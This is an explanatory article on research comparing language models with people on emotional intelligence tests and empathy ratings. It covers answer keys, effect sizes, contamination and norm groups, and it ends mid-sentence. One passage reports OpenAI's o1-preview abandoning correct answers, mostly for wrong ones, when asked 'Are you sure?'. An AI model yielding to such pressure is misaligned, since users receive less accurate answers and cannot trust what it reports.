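# Language models outscoring humans on emotional intelligence tests and empathy ratings

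## What do emotional intelligence tests and empathy ratings measure?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, score above human averages on standard tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% correct answers on five such tests, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. Readers also often rate the models' messages as more empathetic than messages from physicians, therapists and trained crisis responders, according to a research review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and his co-authors, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

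Test scores and readers' ratings are different kinds of evidence, and neither measures what happens to a person who brings a real problem to a chatbot.

### Emotional intelligence as an ability

Psychologists use the term emotional intelligence for two largely unrelated things. Some mean a mixture of traits, motives and beliefs, measured by asking people to describe themselves. A typical item, from MacCann's *What are the Optimum Test Development Decisions for Making Situational Judgment Tests*, is "I know when to speak about my emotional problems to others", with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Others mean the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions, measured with questions that have right and wrong answers. The test results for language models concern this ability.

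The difference between ability tests and self-ratings matters because people are poor judges of their own skill. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, gave 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada an ability test and a questionnaire with items such as "I am an expert at reading other people's emotions". The two scores correlated at −0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

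Their test, the second edition of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, follows a model that divides the ability into four branches:

- **Perceiving** emotions, for instance naming the emotion in a short video of a face.
- **Using** emotions, which Mayer and colleagues now call "connecting": matching an emotion to a bodily sensation, or picking the task that suits a given mood.
- **Understanding** emotions: working out how a feeling will change after an event, or which simpler emotions make up a complex one.
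- **Managing** emotions: choosing the response that will bring about a particular emotional outcome, in oneself or in someone else.

The evidence for four separate branches is uneven. In the sample of 3,000, understanding and managing were so closely related (an estimated correlation of 0.91) that Mayer and colleagues discuss merging them. Perceiving was less closely related to the other branches, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.57. Answers to the questions on using emotions were too inconsistent with one another to give a reliable score for one person.

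All five tests in the study of language models are situational judgement tests, in which each item describes a situation in writing and offers a list of emotions or responses to choose from. They cover only understanding and managing emotions. One of them, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, also has a subtest on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues left it out. A high average on the five tests is therefore not evidence that a model can recognise emotions from facial expressions.

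| Test | Branch | Items | What the test-taker chooses | Basis of the scoring key | People behind the human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) | Understanding | 42 | Mostly the likeliest of five emotions | A theory of emotion | 200 Australian undergraduates |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends | Understanding | 20 | The pair of emotions a character feels | Theory and findings on the cues for each emotion | 180 online workers |
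| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) | Managing | 44 | The most effective of four actions | Expert judgement | 112 Australian undergraduates |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | Managing one's own emotions | 28 | Two of four thoughts | Research on helpful and harmful coping | Students and university staff |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | Managing other people's emotions | 20 | One of five courses of action | A theory of conflict management | Students and university staff |

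The last column shows what "human average" means in these comparisons. It is the mean score of the group used to validate each test, and for most of these tests that group came from a university.

### How an answer comes to count as correct

A sum has a correct answer whatever anyone thinks of it. Questions about feelings do not, and test authors have settled on three substitutes.

One way to set the answer key is by majority opinion. *Consensus Based Measurement* (2005) describes this procedure for fields that lack certified experts and agreed facts. An answer scores higher the closer it is to what most test-takers said, so someone who notices what most people miss would lose marks. A majority key would also suit a language model unusually well, because the model has learned from the writing of very many people, but none of the five tests uses one.

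The second substitute is expert judgement. On the first edition of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, a test-taker earned 0.81 points for choosing an option that 81% of the experts chose. *Consensus Based Measurement* reports that expert and majority answer keys produce substantially similar scores, even though experts may know more than the public. Ordinary people may be well informed about emotions, or the experts may be reporting common opinion.

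In the third approach, test developers derive the answers from a theory. MacCann (2006), in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, based the STEU on the psychologist Ira Roseman's appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, such as whether they wanted it and who caused it. One item reads "By their own actions, a person reaches a goal they wanted to reach", and the options are joy, hope, relief, pride and surprise. Under the theory the answer is pride, because the person caused the success. Many people would also feel joy, but that answer gets no points. Mayer and colleagues object that psychologists disagree about which theory is best, and that even a good theory fits the evidence imperfectly, so some items will have a wrong answer scored as correct.

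Their remedy, veridical scoring, is a more careful kind of expert judgement. Eight psychologists received manuals summarising the research, marked every option, discussed their disagreements and discarded the six items, out of 159, that had no clear answer.

The STEM is an example of a test with an expert key. MacCann says that she and her colleague Richard Roberts interviewed 51 people about everyday emotional events, then asked others to write the best and worst responses to the resulting situations. Twelve experts picked the best option for each item, and a smaller panel rated how effective every option was. *Assessing EI*, the supplement to their 2008 paper on the test, prints both sets of numbers for all 44 items. In item 9, Surbhi starts a new job where he knows nobody and finds his colleagues not especially friendly. Test-takers are asked what would be the most effective thing for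 him to do.

| Option | Share of experts who picked it | Average effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Enjoy time with friends outside work | 0 | 3.8 |
| (b) Concentrate on doing the job well | 0.167 | 4.0 |
| (c) Make an effort to talk to people and be friendly | 0.833 | 5.4 |
| (d) Leave for a better workplace | 0 | 2.4 |

Ten of the twelve experts picked (c) and two picked (b). Under the weighted key, (c) earns 0.833 and (b) earns 0.167. Under a right-or-wrong key, which Schlegel and colleagues describe for the STEM, (c) earns 1 and every other option earns 0. In another version, test-takers rate all four options and lose marks for distance from the experts' ratings. Someone who rated them 3, 4, 5 and 2 would be off by 0.8, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, an average of 0.4.

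The choice of key changes the scores considerably. The twelve experts were unanimous on only three of the 44 items and tied on their top choice for another three. In one item, a junior colleague accuses an employee called Teo of breaking some equipment. The experts split evenly between ignoring the accusation and explaining that the fault lay elsewhere, while the rating panel preferred that Teo learn more about the equipment, an option none of the experts had picked. A test-taker who chose the experts' favourite on every item would score about 0.73 under the weighted key and 1.00 under the right-or-wrong key. Schlegel and colleagues took their human averages from the original publications, so if the published STEM average came from weighted scoring, their comparison would overstate the gap between people and models on that test.

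On the STEM, test-takers also have to choose the most effective response, which may not be what they would do themselves. MacCann classes such "should do" questions as tests of knowledge. Answers to these questions correlate more with intelligence and less with personality than answers to "what would you do?" questions, and they are harder to fake. The two Geneva subtests use the "would do" wording but still score answers against a key, so a test-taker who knows the recommended answer can give it.

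### What people mean by empathy

The psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that "everybody comes up with a definition" of empathy, "but nobody agrees." He and his co-authors want researchers to report results using the name of the specific process they studied instead of the general word "empathy." Three such processes are relevant here. Cognitive empathy, or perspective taking, is working out what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is sharing some of that feeling. Empathic concern is caring about the person's welfare and wanting to help.

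Perceived empathy is how empathetic a reader or recipient judges a message to be, which is separate from what the sender understands, feels or wants. A doctor may understand exactly why a patient is frightened, share some of the fear and want to help, but if the doctor sends only two curt lines between appointments, the patient will probably not find them empathetic. A stranger who copies the words of a condolence card may feel nothing and still be thought kind.

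Rating studies measure only perceived empathy. Raters see a text but not what produced it, so a writer who feels nothing can still score high. Ability tests measure reasoning about emotions. Schlegel and colleagues note that some researchers call this reasoning cognitive empathy, but none of their five tests could detect shared feeling or concern.

### How a rating study works

Researchers begin with messages in which people describe a worry, a loss or a medical question, either taken from a public forum or written by volunteers. Some studies use human replies that already exist, such as physicians' answers to strangers online, while others ask professionals or ordinary participants to write them. The researchers then give a model the same messages, with or without an instruction to be supportive.

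Raters score each reply, commonly on a five- or seven-point scale from "not at all empathetic" to "very empathetic". In some studies they also score quality or warmth, or pick the reply they prefer. The raters may be the people who wrote the original messages, but often they are proxy raters, who judge replies meant for somebody else. Proxy raters can tell whether a reply sounds understanding, but it is harder for them to judge whether it reflects an accurate understanding of the person who wrote the message.

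Empathy ratings also depend on who raters believe wrote the reply. In a blind study, raters see unlabelled text. In a labelled study, researchers tell them that a person or an AI wrote it, sometimes falsely. The resulting change in the rating is called the label effect. The Association for Psychological Science reports that models do well in blind comparisons and that ratings fall when readers learn an AI wrote the reply.

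Results also depend on who the human writers were and how much time they had. A physician answering strangers for free in spare minutes is easier to outscore than the same physician paid to write a comforting letter. If the researchers don't define empathy for the raters, each rater uses their own definition, so the score may mix understanding with politeness, effort or length.

### How large is a difference in ratings?

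Studies use different scales, so researchers convert the gap between two averages into a standardised mean difference, usually written SMD or *d*:

*d* = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average rating of the AI replies, M₂ the average rating of the human replies, and s the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their own group's average. With n₁ and n₂ ratings in the two groups,

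s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

If AI replies average 4.0, human replies average 3.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then *d* is 0.5. A variant called Hedges' *g* multiplies *d* by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) to correct a slight overestimate in small samples. With 20 ratings in each group, the correction reduces *d* by about 2%.

A more intuitive figure is the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply outscores a randomly chosen human one. Suppose both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread s. The difference between one AI rating and one human rating then follows a bell curve too, with mean M₁ − M₂ and standard deviation s√2. The chance that this difference is above zero is

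Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. A *d* of 0.2 gives 56%, 0.5 gives 64%, 0.8 gives 71% and 1.0 gives 76%. Even a difference that psychologists call large leaves the human reply ahead more than a quarter of the time. The conversion is approximate, because ratings on a five-point scale produce ties and bunch near the top.

The size of *d* also depends on what variation the researchers include in the spread. In the example above, suppose that real differences between replies contribute a standard deviation of 0.6 and disagreement between raters contributes 0.8, which combine to give 1.0. If the researchers first average four raters' scores for each reply, much of the disagreement cancels out and the spread drops to about 0.72. This raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.69, even though the replies are the same. Two studies with the same *d* may therefore have found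 different gaps in average ratings.

### How chat models learn to answer

A chat model's training is relevant to both its test scores and its empathy ratings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of human writing, often trillions of word fragments, and then trains it on examples of instructions and good responses. Next, people (or another model standing in for them) compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. So by the time a chat model enters a rating study, its developer has already tuned it on judgements much like those the raters will make, and human helpers get no comparable practice.

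### What the tests predict in people

Scores on ability tests correlate strongly with scores on ordinary intelligence tests. Mayer and colleagues treat emotional intelligence as one of several broad intelligences, like verbal and spatial ability, and expect it to correlate with the others at around 0.60 after correction for measurement error. MacCann found a correlation of 0.73 between emotional intelligence and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary) among 181 psychology students. In another group of 118, the correlation with general cognitive ability was 0.66. She concluded that the skills her tests measure are probably part of crystallised intelligence.

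The overlap between emotional intelligence and other abilities varies by branch. Völker (2020), in *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, tested 188 students and found that recognising, understanding and managing emotions correlated mainly with general knowledge and verbal skill, while regulating one's own emotions had the weakest correlations with other abilities. Findings for the STEM are mixed. Its scores correlated strongly with vocabulary in one of MacCann's samples, yet *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence (EI)* reports a significant correlation with intelligence for the STEU but not for the STEM.

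Emotional intelligence scores correlate modestly with job performance. *Affectively effective*, a paper on emotional intelligence at work, cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) with correlations of 0.16 and 0.21. The larger correlation corresponds to about 4% of the variation in performance, and it fell to 0.07 once the researchers adjusted for other differences between people. *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* reports somewhat higher correlations, from 0.24 to 0.30 across ability tests and two kinds of questionnaire. For performance at school and university, *Emotional intelligence predicts academic performance* reports a correlation of 0.24 for ability tests, twice the figure for self-ratings.

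There is less evidence on social outcomes, but one result is in the direction the theory predicts. MacCann reports that among 367 medical students, ability scores correlated at 0.23 with grades in interpersonal courses and at only 0.08 with grades in academic ones. Findings on well-being are mixed. Among MacCann's 149 Sydney volunteers, those who scored higher on either of her tests reported less anxiety, but among her 181 students, neither test was related to loneliness, life satisfaction or current stress.

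## How far do language models outscore people on emotional intelligence tests?

Since early 2023, language models have scored above the human average on most of the emotional intelligence tests researchers have given them. Their lead was about one standard deviation of the human scores on a test of recognising blended emotions, and nearly four on a test of managing emotions. GPT-4 scored at or below the human average on parts of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test. Some of this variation comes from how each test awards points.

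### Results from 2023

The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale measures how finely people can put feelings into words. Test-takers read 20 short scenes and write down what they and another person in the scene would feel. Scorers award up to five points per scene for the complexity of the description, and the manual has no list of right answers. Describing a bodily sensation earns few points, naming a single emotion earns more, and describing a different blend of emotions for each person earns the full five.

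Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations*, gave the scenes to the free version of ChatGPT, replacing "you" with "human" because the model could not report its own feelings. ChatGPT scored 85 out of 100 in January 2023 and 98 in February, after an update. In the comparison sample of 750 French people, men averaged 56 (standard deviation 9.7) and women 59 (standard deviation 9.2). ChatGPT therefore scored almost three standard deviations above both averages in January and more than four above them in February.

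Elyoseph and colleagues wrote five new scenes to check that the model was not drawing on earlier knowledge of the test, and it scored 24 out of 25 on them. Two psychologists also rated how well the emotions fitted the original scenes, giving an average of 9.8 out of 10. Their judgement matters because the scale itself gives credit for complexity, so an answer that lists many feelings scores higher than one that names only the right feeling. In January, ChatGPT's answer to a scene about praise from a boss listed the employee's feelings as pride and accomplishment. The February answer was more than twice as long and listed pride, validation, relief, motivation and confidence. Some of the 13-point rise may reflect longer answers.

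In 2024, *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reported that ChatGPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard both scored 97, compared with the same French averages. The scale can't distinguish between models that score this high.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 scored an "emotional quotient" of 117, on a scale like that of IQ. Their new test has 40 short stories, and after each one the test-taker divides ten points among four emotions. The answer key is the average division chosen by 541 university students, so the test relies on majority opinion.

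In one story, a model aeroplane crashes a minute after take-off, and its builder notices a part she could improve. The students gave her, on average, 3.56 points for feeling expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. A test-taker's score on the story is the distance from that key:

D = √[(a₁ − k₁)² + (a₂ − k₂)² + (a₃ − k₃)² + (a₄ − k₄)²]

Here a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's points and k₁ to k₄ are the key's, and a smaller distance means a better answer. An answer of 4, 3, 1 and 2 is 1.0 away from the key, while putting all ten points on "frustrated" is 9.8 away.

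The students' distances averaged 2.79 over the 40 stories, with a standard deviation of 0.82. GPT-4 averaged 1.89, better than 89% of the students. Wang and colleagues then converted the distances to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

This scoring favours test-takers who hedge. Someone who gave every emotion 2.5 points without reading the story would be 1.7 away from the key on the aeroplane story and 1.1 away on the other printed example, about a woman whose tumour is unlikely to be cured. Both distances are smaller than GPT-4's average. Two stories are too few to tell how well the strategy would work on all 40, but they make a lead of about one standard deviation on this test less impressive.

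Most other models of the time were close to the human average. An early version of Claude scored 106, GPT-3.5 scored 103, and the small open model Koala scored 83. Three of the 18 models could not complete the test, and for the rest Wang and colleagues counted the best result after trying different prompts. They also examined whether models did well and badly on the same stories as people. Koala scored lowest but had the most humanlike pattern. Its correlation with the average human pattern was 0.43, compared with 0.20 for a typical person. Vicuna scored above average, but its correlation was almost zero. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that some models reach human-level scores in a different way from people.

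### GPT-4 on the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test

In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 six of the eight sections of the Russian version of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, which has norms from 3,827 people. They left out the two sections that consist of photographs, which the model could not handle well at the time, so the result is not a score for the full test and does not cover perceiving emotions. They asked each question in a new chat and repeated the whole procedure three times.

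On this test, too, 100 is the human average and 15 points are one standard deviation. GPT-4's scores differed sharply by branch:

| Branch | Three runs | Approximate percentile among people |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | 124, 128, 117 | 87th to 97th |
| Managing emotions | 108, 103, 110 | 58th to 75th |
| Using emotions | 85, 86, 88 | 16th to 21st |

The percentiles assume that human scores follow a bell curve.

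The low score for using emotions deserves less weight than the other two. People's scores on such questions are unreliable, and GPT-4 changed its answer between runs on 40% of these questions, compared with 22% across all six sections. Within this branch, GPT-4 did worst at choosing which feelings would help with a given activity (73 to 81) and scored near the average at matching bodily sensations to emotions (90 to 104).

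GPT-4 scored only slightly above average on managing emotions, whereas the models that Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro tested half a year later scored far above people on three other tests of the same ability. The models, language, questions and scoring keys all differed, so the contrast cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Still, a large lead on one test of managing emotions does not guarantee a large lead on another.

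### Choosing the best and worst response

Some situational judgement tests also measure social skills that psychologists do not call emotional intelligence. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, used one on teamwork. It has 12 situations with four possible actions each, and the test-taker picks the best and the worst action. Each choice earns a point if it matches the judgement of 109 experts, loses a point if it is the opposite (such as picking the worst action as the best), and otherwise scores zero. Total scores run from −24 to 24. The answer key was not public, so it was less likely that a chatbot had been trained on it.

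The human sample was a demanding comparison group of 276 applicants for pilot training, who took the test as part of their selection. They averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Five chatbots each took the test ten times.

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, about 1.6 standard deviations above the applicants.
- Microsoft Copilot averaged 17.5 and the assistant of the search company You.com 16.8, both significantly above the applicants.
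- ChatGPT averaged 14.5 and Google's Gemini 13.9, neither of them distinguishable from the applicants.

The chatbots consistently failed on some situations, which the averages don't show. In one situation, no chatbot picked the experts' best action in any of its ten runs, although 59% of the applicants did. In another, the chatbots identified the worst action 28% of the time, compared with 69% for the applicants. Gemini and You.com's assistant sometimes named the same action as the best in one run and the worst in another. Most errors were mild, however. Across all the chatbots, 70% of choices matched the experts' and another 19% were the next most suitable option.

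### Six models on five tests

Schlegel and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison, testing ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and January 2025. They gave each model each test ten times, in separate conversations and with the original instructions. Their preregistered plan covered only ChatGPT-4, with one run per test, and they added the other models and the repeats later.

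The five tests are the ones described in the previous section. One situation from each gives an idea of the material:

- **Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU):** an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace.
- **Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends:** a paragraph describes Rachel's heartbeat, thoughts and behaviour at a concert by her favourite band.
- **Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM):** Martina wins a sought-after contract but must fly to the location and has a phobia of flying.
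- **Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation:** a boss complains that you neglected other work while you completed a major project.
- **Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management:** a colleague who has lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting.

The table gives the share of available points. The last two rows are calculated from the scoring rules and the published averages.

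| | STEU | Blends | STEM | Regulation | Management | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Copilot 365 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
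| **All six models** | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| **People** | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation, people | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 | |
| Expected score from guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Models' lead in human standard deviations | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 | |

Every model beat the human average on every test. *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, the University of Geneva's press release on the study, gives the models' mean score as 82%. The narrowest lead, measured in human standard deviations, was ChatGPT-4's on the Blends test, at about 0.7. If human scores follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of people would outscore ChatGPT-4 on that test.

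The models' lowest scores were on the test of managing other people's emotions, where Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.67, Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.68, and ChatGPT-o1, which tied for the best overall mean, 0.74. People also found this test the hardest, so even Gemini scored more than a standard deviation above them. The questions offer five styles of handling conflict, such as accommodating the other person, compromising or avoiding the issue, and each style is the correct answer to four of the 20 questions. Always choosing the most accommodating option would therefore score 0.20, so agreeableness alone cannot explain the models' scores.

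Two of the larger leads need qualification. The STEM figure of 3.7 depends on an unusually small spread in the scores of the 112 undergraduates who supplied the average, and a later sample of 90 people averaged 0.69 on the test's short form. On the Regulation test, choosing one helpful and one unhelpful thought earns half a point, so guessing would average 0.50, barely below the human average of 0.56. Many of the university students and staff who took it probably scored low because they answered the question as worded and reported the unhelpful thoughts they really would have, not because they know almost nothing about helpful ways to think.

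Schlegel and colleagues report effect sizes from 1.1 to 4.1, somewhat larger than those in the table, because they pool the spread of human scores with the much smaller spread of the models' 60 runs. Repeated runs of one model usually gave nearly the same score. Different models also tended to get the same questions right, with an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models matched people less closely, with a correlation of 0.46 between how often people and models answered each question correctly. Mittelstädt and colleagues found the same correlation for their chatbots and pilot applicants.

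### Later models on related tests

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models 33 of the STEU's 42 questions. They removed the other nine because reviewers thought the answers might reasonably depend on a person's background. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 30 of the 33 correctly (91%), and DeepSeek-R1 scored 85%. Several small models scored between 64% and 73%, and the smallest model from Microsoft's Phi family scored 55%. These scores are only roughly comparable with the Australian undergraduates' 60% on the full test, since the removed questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. Still, the comparison suggests that a model needs a certain size or quality of training to clearly outscore people.

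Fang and colleagues then added an invented profile of the user to each model's instructions. The test questions concern other people, so the profile should have made no difference, but scores changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models and nearly always fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 91% to 80% with profiles of wealthy, well-connected users and to 77% with profiles of users facing hardship. Llama 3.2 90B dropped from 85% to 65% and 62% respectively, close to the undergraduates' average. Chatbots that remember their users use similar information, so a model may score higher when tested without a profile than it would in everyday use.

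A model can lose points on the STEU for a reasonable answer. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated the plausibility of answers that the key counts as wrong. Some of the models' wrong answers turned out to be reasonable interpretations of the situation. A difference of a few points between two high-scoring models may therefore show only which one agrees more closely with the theory behind the test.

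Language models also outscored people on questions about professional judgement, as they did on teamwork. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* (Alohali, Almusaeeb and colleagues, 2025) used 40 questions from a commercial question bank for the first US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, scored 97.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 87.5% and GPT-4 scored 75%, while the bank's users, mostly medical students in their first two years, averaged 64%. Only 19 of the questions were about communication, and the rest covered ethics, patient safety and health policy. On the communication questions, o1 scored 95% and the users 65%.

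After each answer, the researchers asked "Are you sure?" Four of the five models never changed an answer. The preview version of o1 changed 12 answers, mostly from right to wrong, and its score fell from 90% to 77.5%. Its successor, released within months, did not have this problem.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have since replaced those in all these comparisons with human averages. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* still cited Schlegel and colleagues' scores of 81% for models and 56% for people in October 2026. Researchers have tested newer models on similar material, but mostly without a human average for comparison. For example, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, compared nine models, including GPT-5, with one another.

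Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Professionalism*, tested the free versions of six chatbots in April 2026, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used the official practice paper for a situational judgement test that British doctors take when applying for specialist training. The chatbots earned between 59% and 71% of the marks, with a mean of 66%. This mean is not comparable with the 81% in the 2025 study. Ahmed and colleagues did not give the practice paper to any doctors.

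Much of the shortfall came from questions that asked the chatbots to put four or five actions in order. They earned 57% of the marks on these, compared with 80% on questions that asked them to pick the three best actions from a list of eight or more. On the ordering questions, Ahmed and colleagues gave a mark only for an action in exactly the right position, whereas the real exam gives partial credit for near misses. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, the answer B, C, D, E, A earns nothing under their marking, even though four of the five actions are in the right order relative to one another. Guessing would also earn less on the ordering questions (about 21%) than on the selection questions (up to 38%). The difference in scores therefore partly reflects the marking, though the chatbots may also be worse at fine distinctions between acceptable actions.

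Ahmed and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4, an older model, scored at the 92nd percentile of applicants on a professional readiness exam for American medical schools. Candidates rate each possible response separately, without ranking them.

*CAREBench* (2026) compares models with people who judged another person's emotions. Models matched or beat these observers at rating how a person appraised an event, estimating the intensity of emotions and identifying negative emotions. They did worse at reasoning about the appraisals and identifying positive emotions. The models were generally good at telling whether a person felt good or bad, but weaker when the answer depended on who was responsible for an event or how much control the person had over it, which is what separates guilt from anger, or pride from joy.

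## Do the test scores show understanding of emotions or skill at taking tests?

A model could score well on an emotional intelligence test without working out what anybody feels. Its training data may have included the questions and answers, or it may apply textbook rules that match the answer key. The size of its lead over humans also depends on which people the researchers compared it with and which statistical methods they used.

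### Published items and answer keys

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is a real possibility for at least two of the five tests that Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro used. *Assessing EI* prints the STEM questions with the experts' verdicts on them, and all 42 STEU questions with the correct option in bold. In *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence*, Austin (2010) described both tests and their scoring keys as freely available. The Blends test questions are online too. Copyright protects the Regulation questions, so Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of them. They do not mention contamination among the limitations of their study.

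A model that had memorised the answer keys would score close to 100% on the two tests with published answers. The six models averaged 78% on both, and ChatGPT-4 missed about 12 of the 42 STEU questions. The models did no better on these two tests than on the others. Excluding the points expected from guessing, they earned 69% to 73% of the remaining points on four of the tests, including the copyrighted one, and 81% on Blends.

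This comparison is rough, because the tests differ in difficulty and copyright does not keep a text out of a training set. The comparison makes it unlikely that a model memorised a whole test, but the model may still have seen some of the items or a discussion of them.

Two results on other tests also suggest that contamination is not the main explanation. ChatGPT scored 24 out of 25 on the five scenes that Elyoseph and colleagues wrote for their study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly outscored pilot applicants on a teamwork test with an unpublished answer key. Neither result shows how the models would do on unseen questions in the format of the five tests.

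### Answers that follow the textbook

Even a model that had never seen the test questions could have read the theory behind the answer key. The STEU covers 14 emotions, and *Validity evidence for the situational judgment test paradigm in emotional intelligence measurement* (Libbrecht and Lievens, 2012) describes its 42 questions as 14 abstract ones, 14 about work and 14 about private life. Three of the questions concern relief: an unwanted situation stops, Eve's irritating neighbour moves to a different state, and an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. A single rule, that people feel relief when something unpleasant ends, answers all three. Someone who had learned such a rule for each of the 14 emotions could do very well on the whole test.

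The Regulation test is open to a similar shortcut. Its helpful options all use one of five strategies, such as acceptance or turning one's mind to something positive, and its harmful options use one of four, such as rumination or blaming oneself. In the question about the boss who complains of neglected work, the options are:

- thinking that you should have been better organised (self-blame)
- accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied (acceptance)
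- thinking about the client's very positive feedback (positive refocusing)
- deciding that the boss is always unfair (blaming others)

A test-taker who knows the list can sort the options without imagining the situation.

The STEM is not based on a single theory, but its experts often preferred conventional advice. In a question about a workmate who delivers information late, all twelve experts chose explaining the urgency over getting angry, working harder or never relying on the workmate again. Books and websites on managing people contain a lot of this kind of advice.

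People also do well on these tests by drawing on what they have learned. Libbrecht and Lievens cite an early validation study in which vocabulary correlated 0.49 with STEU scores and 0.41 with STEM scores. Among their own 850 medical students, neither test correlated strongly with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It would be inconsistent to count learned knowledge as emotional intelligence in a student but dismiss it as a trick in a model. Recognising that a neighbour's departure is an example of something unpleasant ending is also part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding.

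I think this reply answers the charge that textbook knowledge is cheating, but it also limits what the scores can show. Austin points out that test-takers solve actual problems on an ordinary intelligence test, whereas here they give a view about a hypothetical one. Someone could know that a lonely new employee should make an effort to talk to people without being able to draw him into a conversation. This limitation applies to human test-takers too.

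Schlegel and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that models do more than apply rules. People and models tended to do well on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.46, which the researchers take as a sign that both may use the cues in the text in a similar way. This evidence is weak because the correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation between questions, and vague questions or doubtful answer keys would lower the scores of people and models alike.

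### The people behind the human average

In the second part of their study, Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests to 467 native English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States, providing a second human average. Most of these participants were in their thirties or older, whereas the norm groups for four of the five tests were largely students in their early twenties.

| Test | Norm group | Online participants | Six models | Models' lead over online participants, in the participants' standard deviations |
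|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 0.52 | 0.69 (short form) | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| STEU | 0.60 | 0.63 (short form) | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Blends | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Regulation | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| Management | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1.4 |

The models stay ahead of people on every test. On the three tests that people and models took in the same form, the choice of human comparison group matters only for Management, where switching groups narrows the gap from 0.30 to 0.21.

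The first two rows need more caution, because the online participants took short forms and the models took the full tests. The short STEM has 18 of the 44 questions. Developers choose questions for a short form partly by how well each one separates stronger from weaker test-takers, so a short form may be easier or harder than the full test. For example, in *Development of the situational test of emotional understanding* (2014), Allen, Weissman and colleagues used a statistical model of 822 people's answers to pick 19 of the 42 STEU questions.

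There is a further problem with the STEM. The norm of 0.52 is probably not a share of correct answers at all, because MacCann describes the multiple-choice version as scored with the weighted key, under which even a perfect test-taker gets only about 0.73. Her figures allow a check. She reports that the answers of the 112 students had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.68. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the questions on a test:

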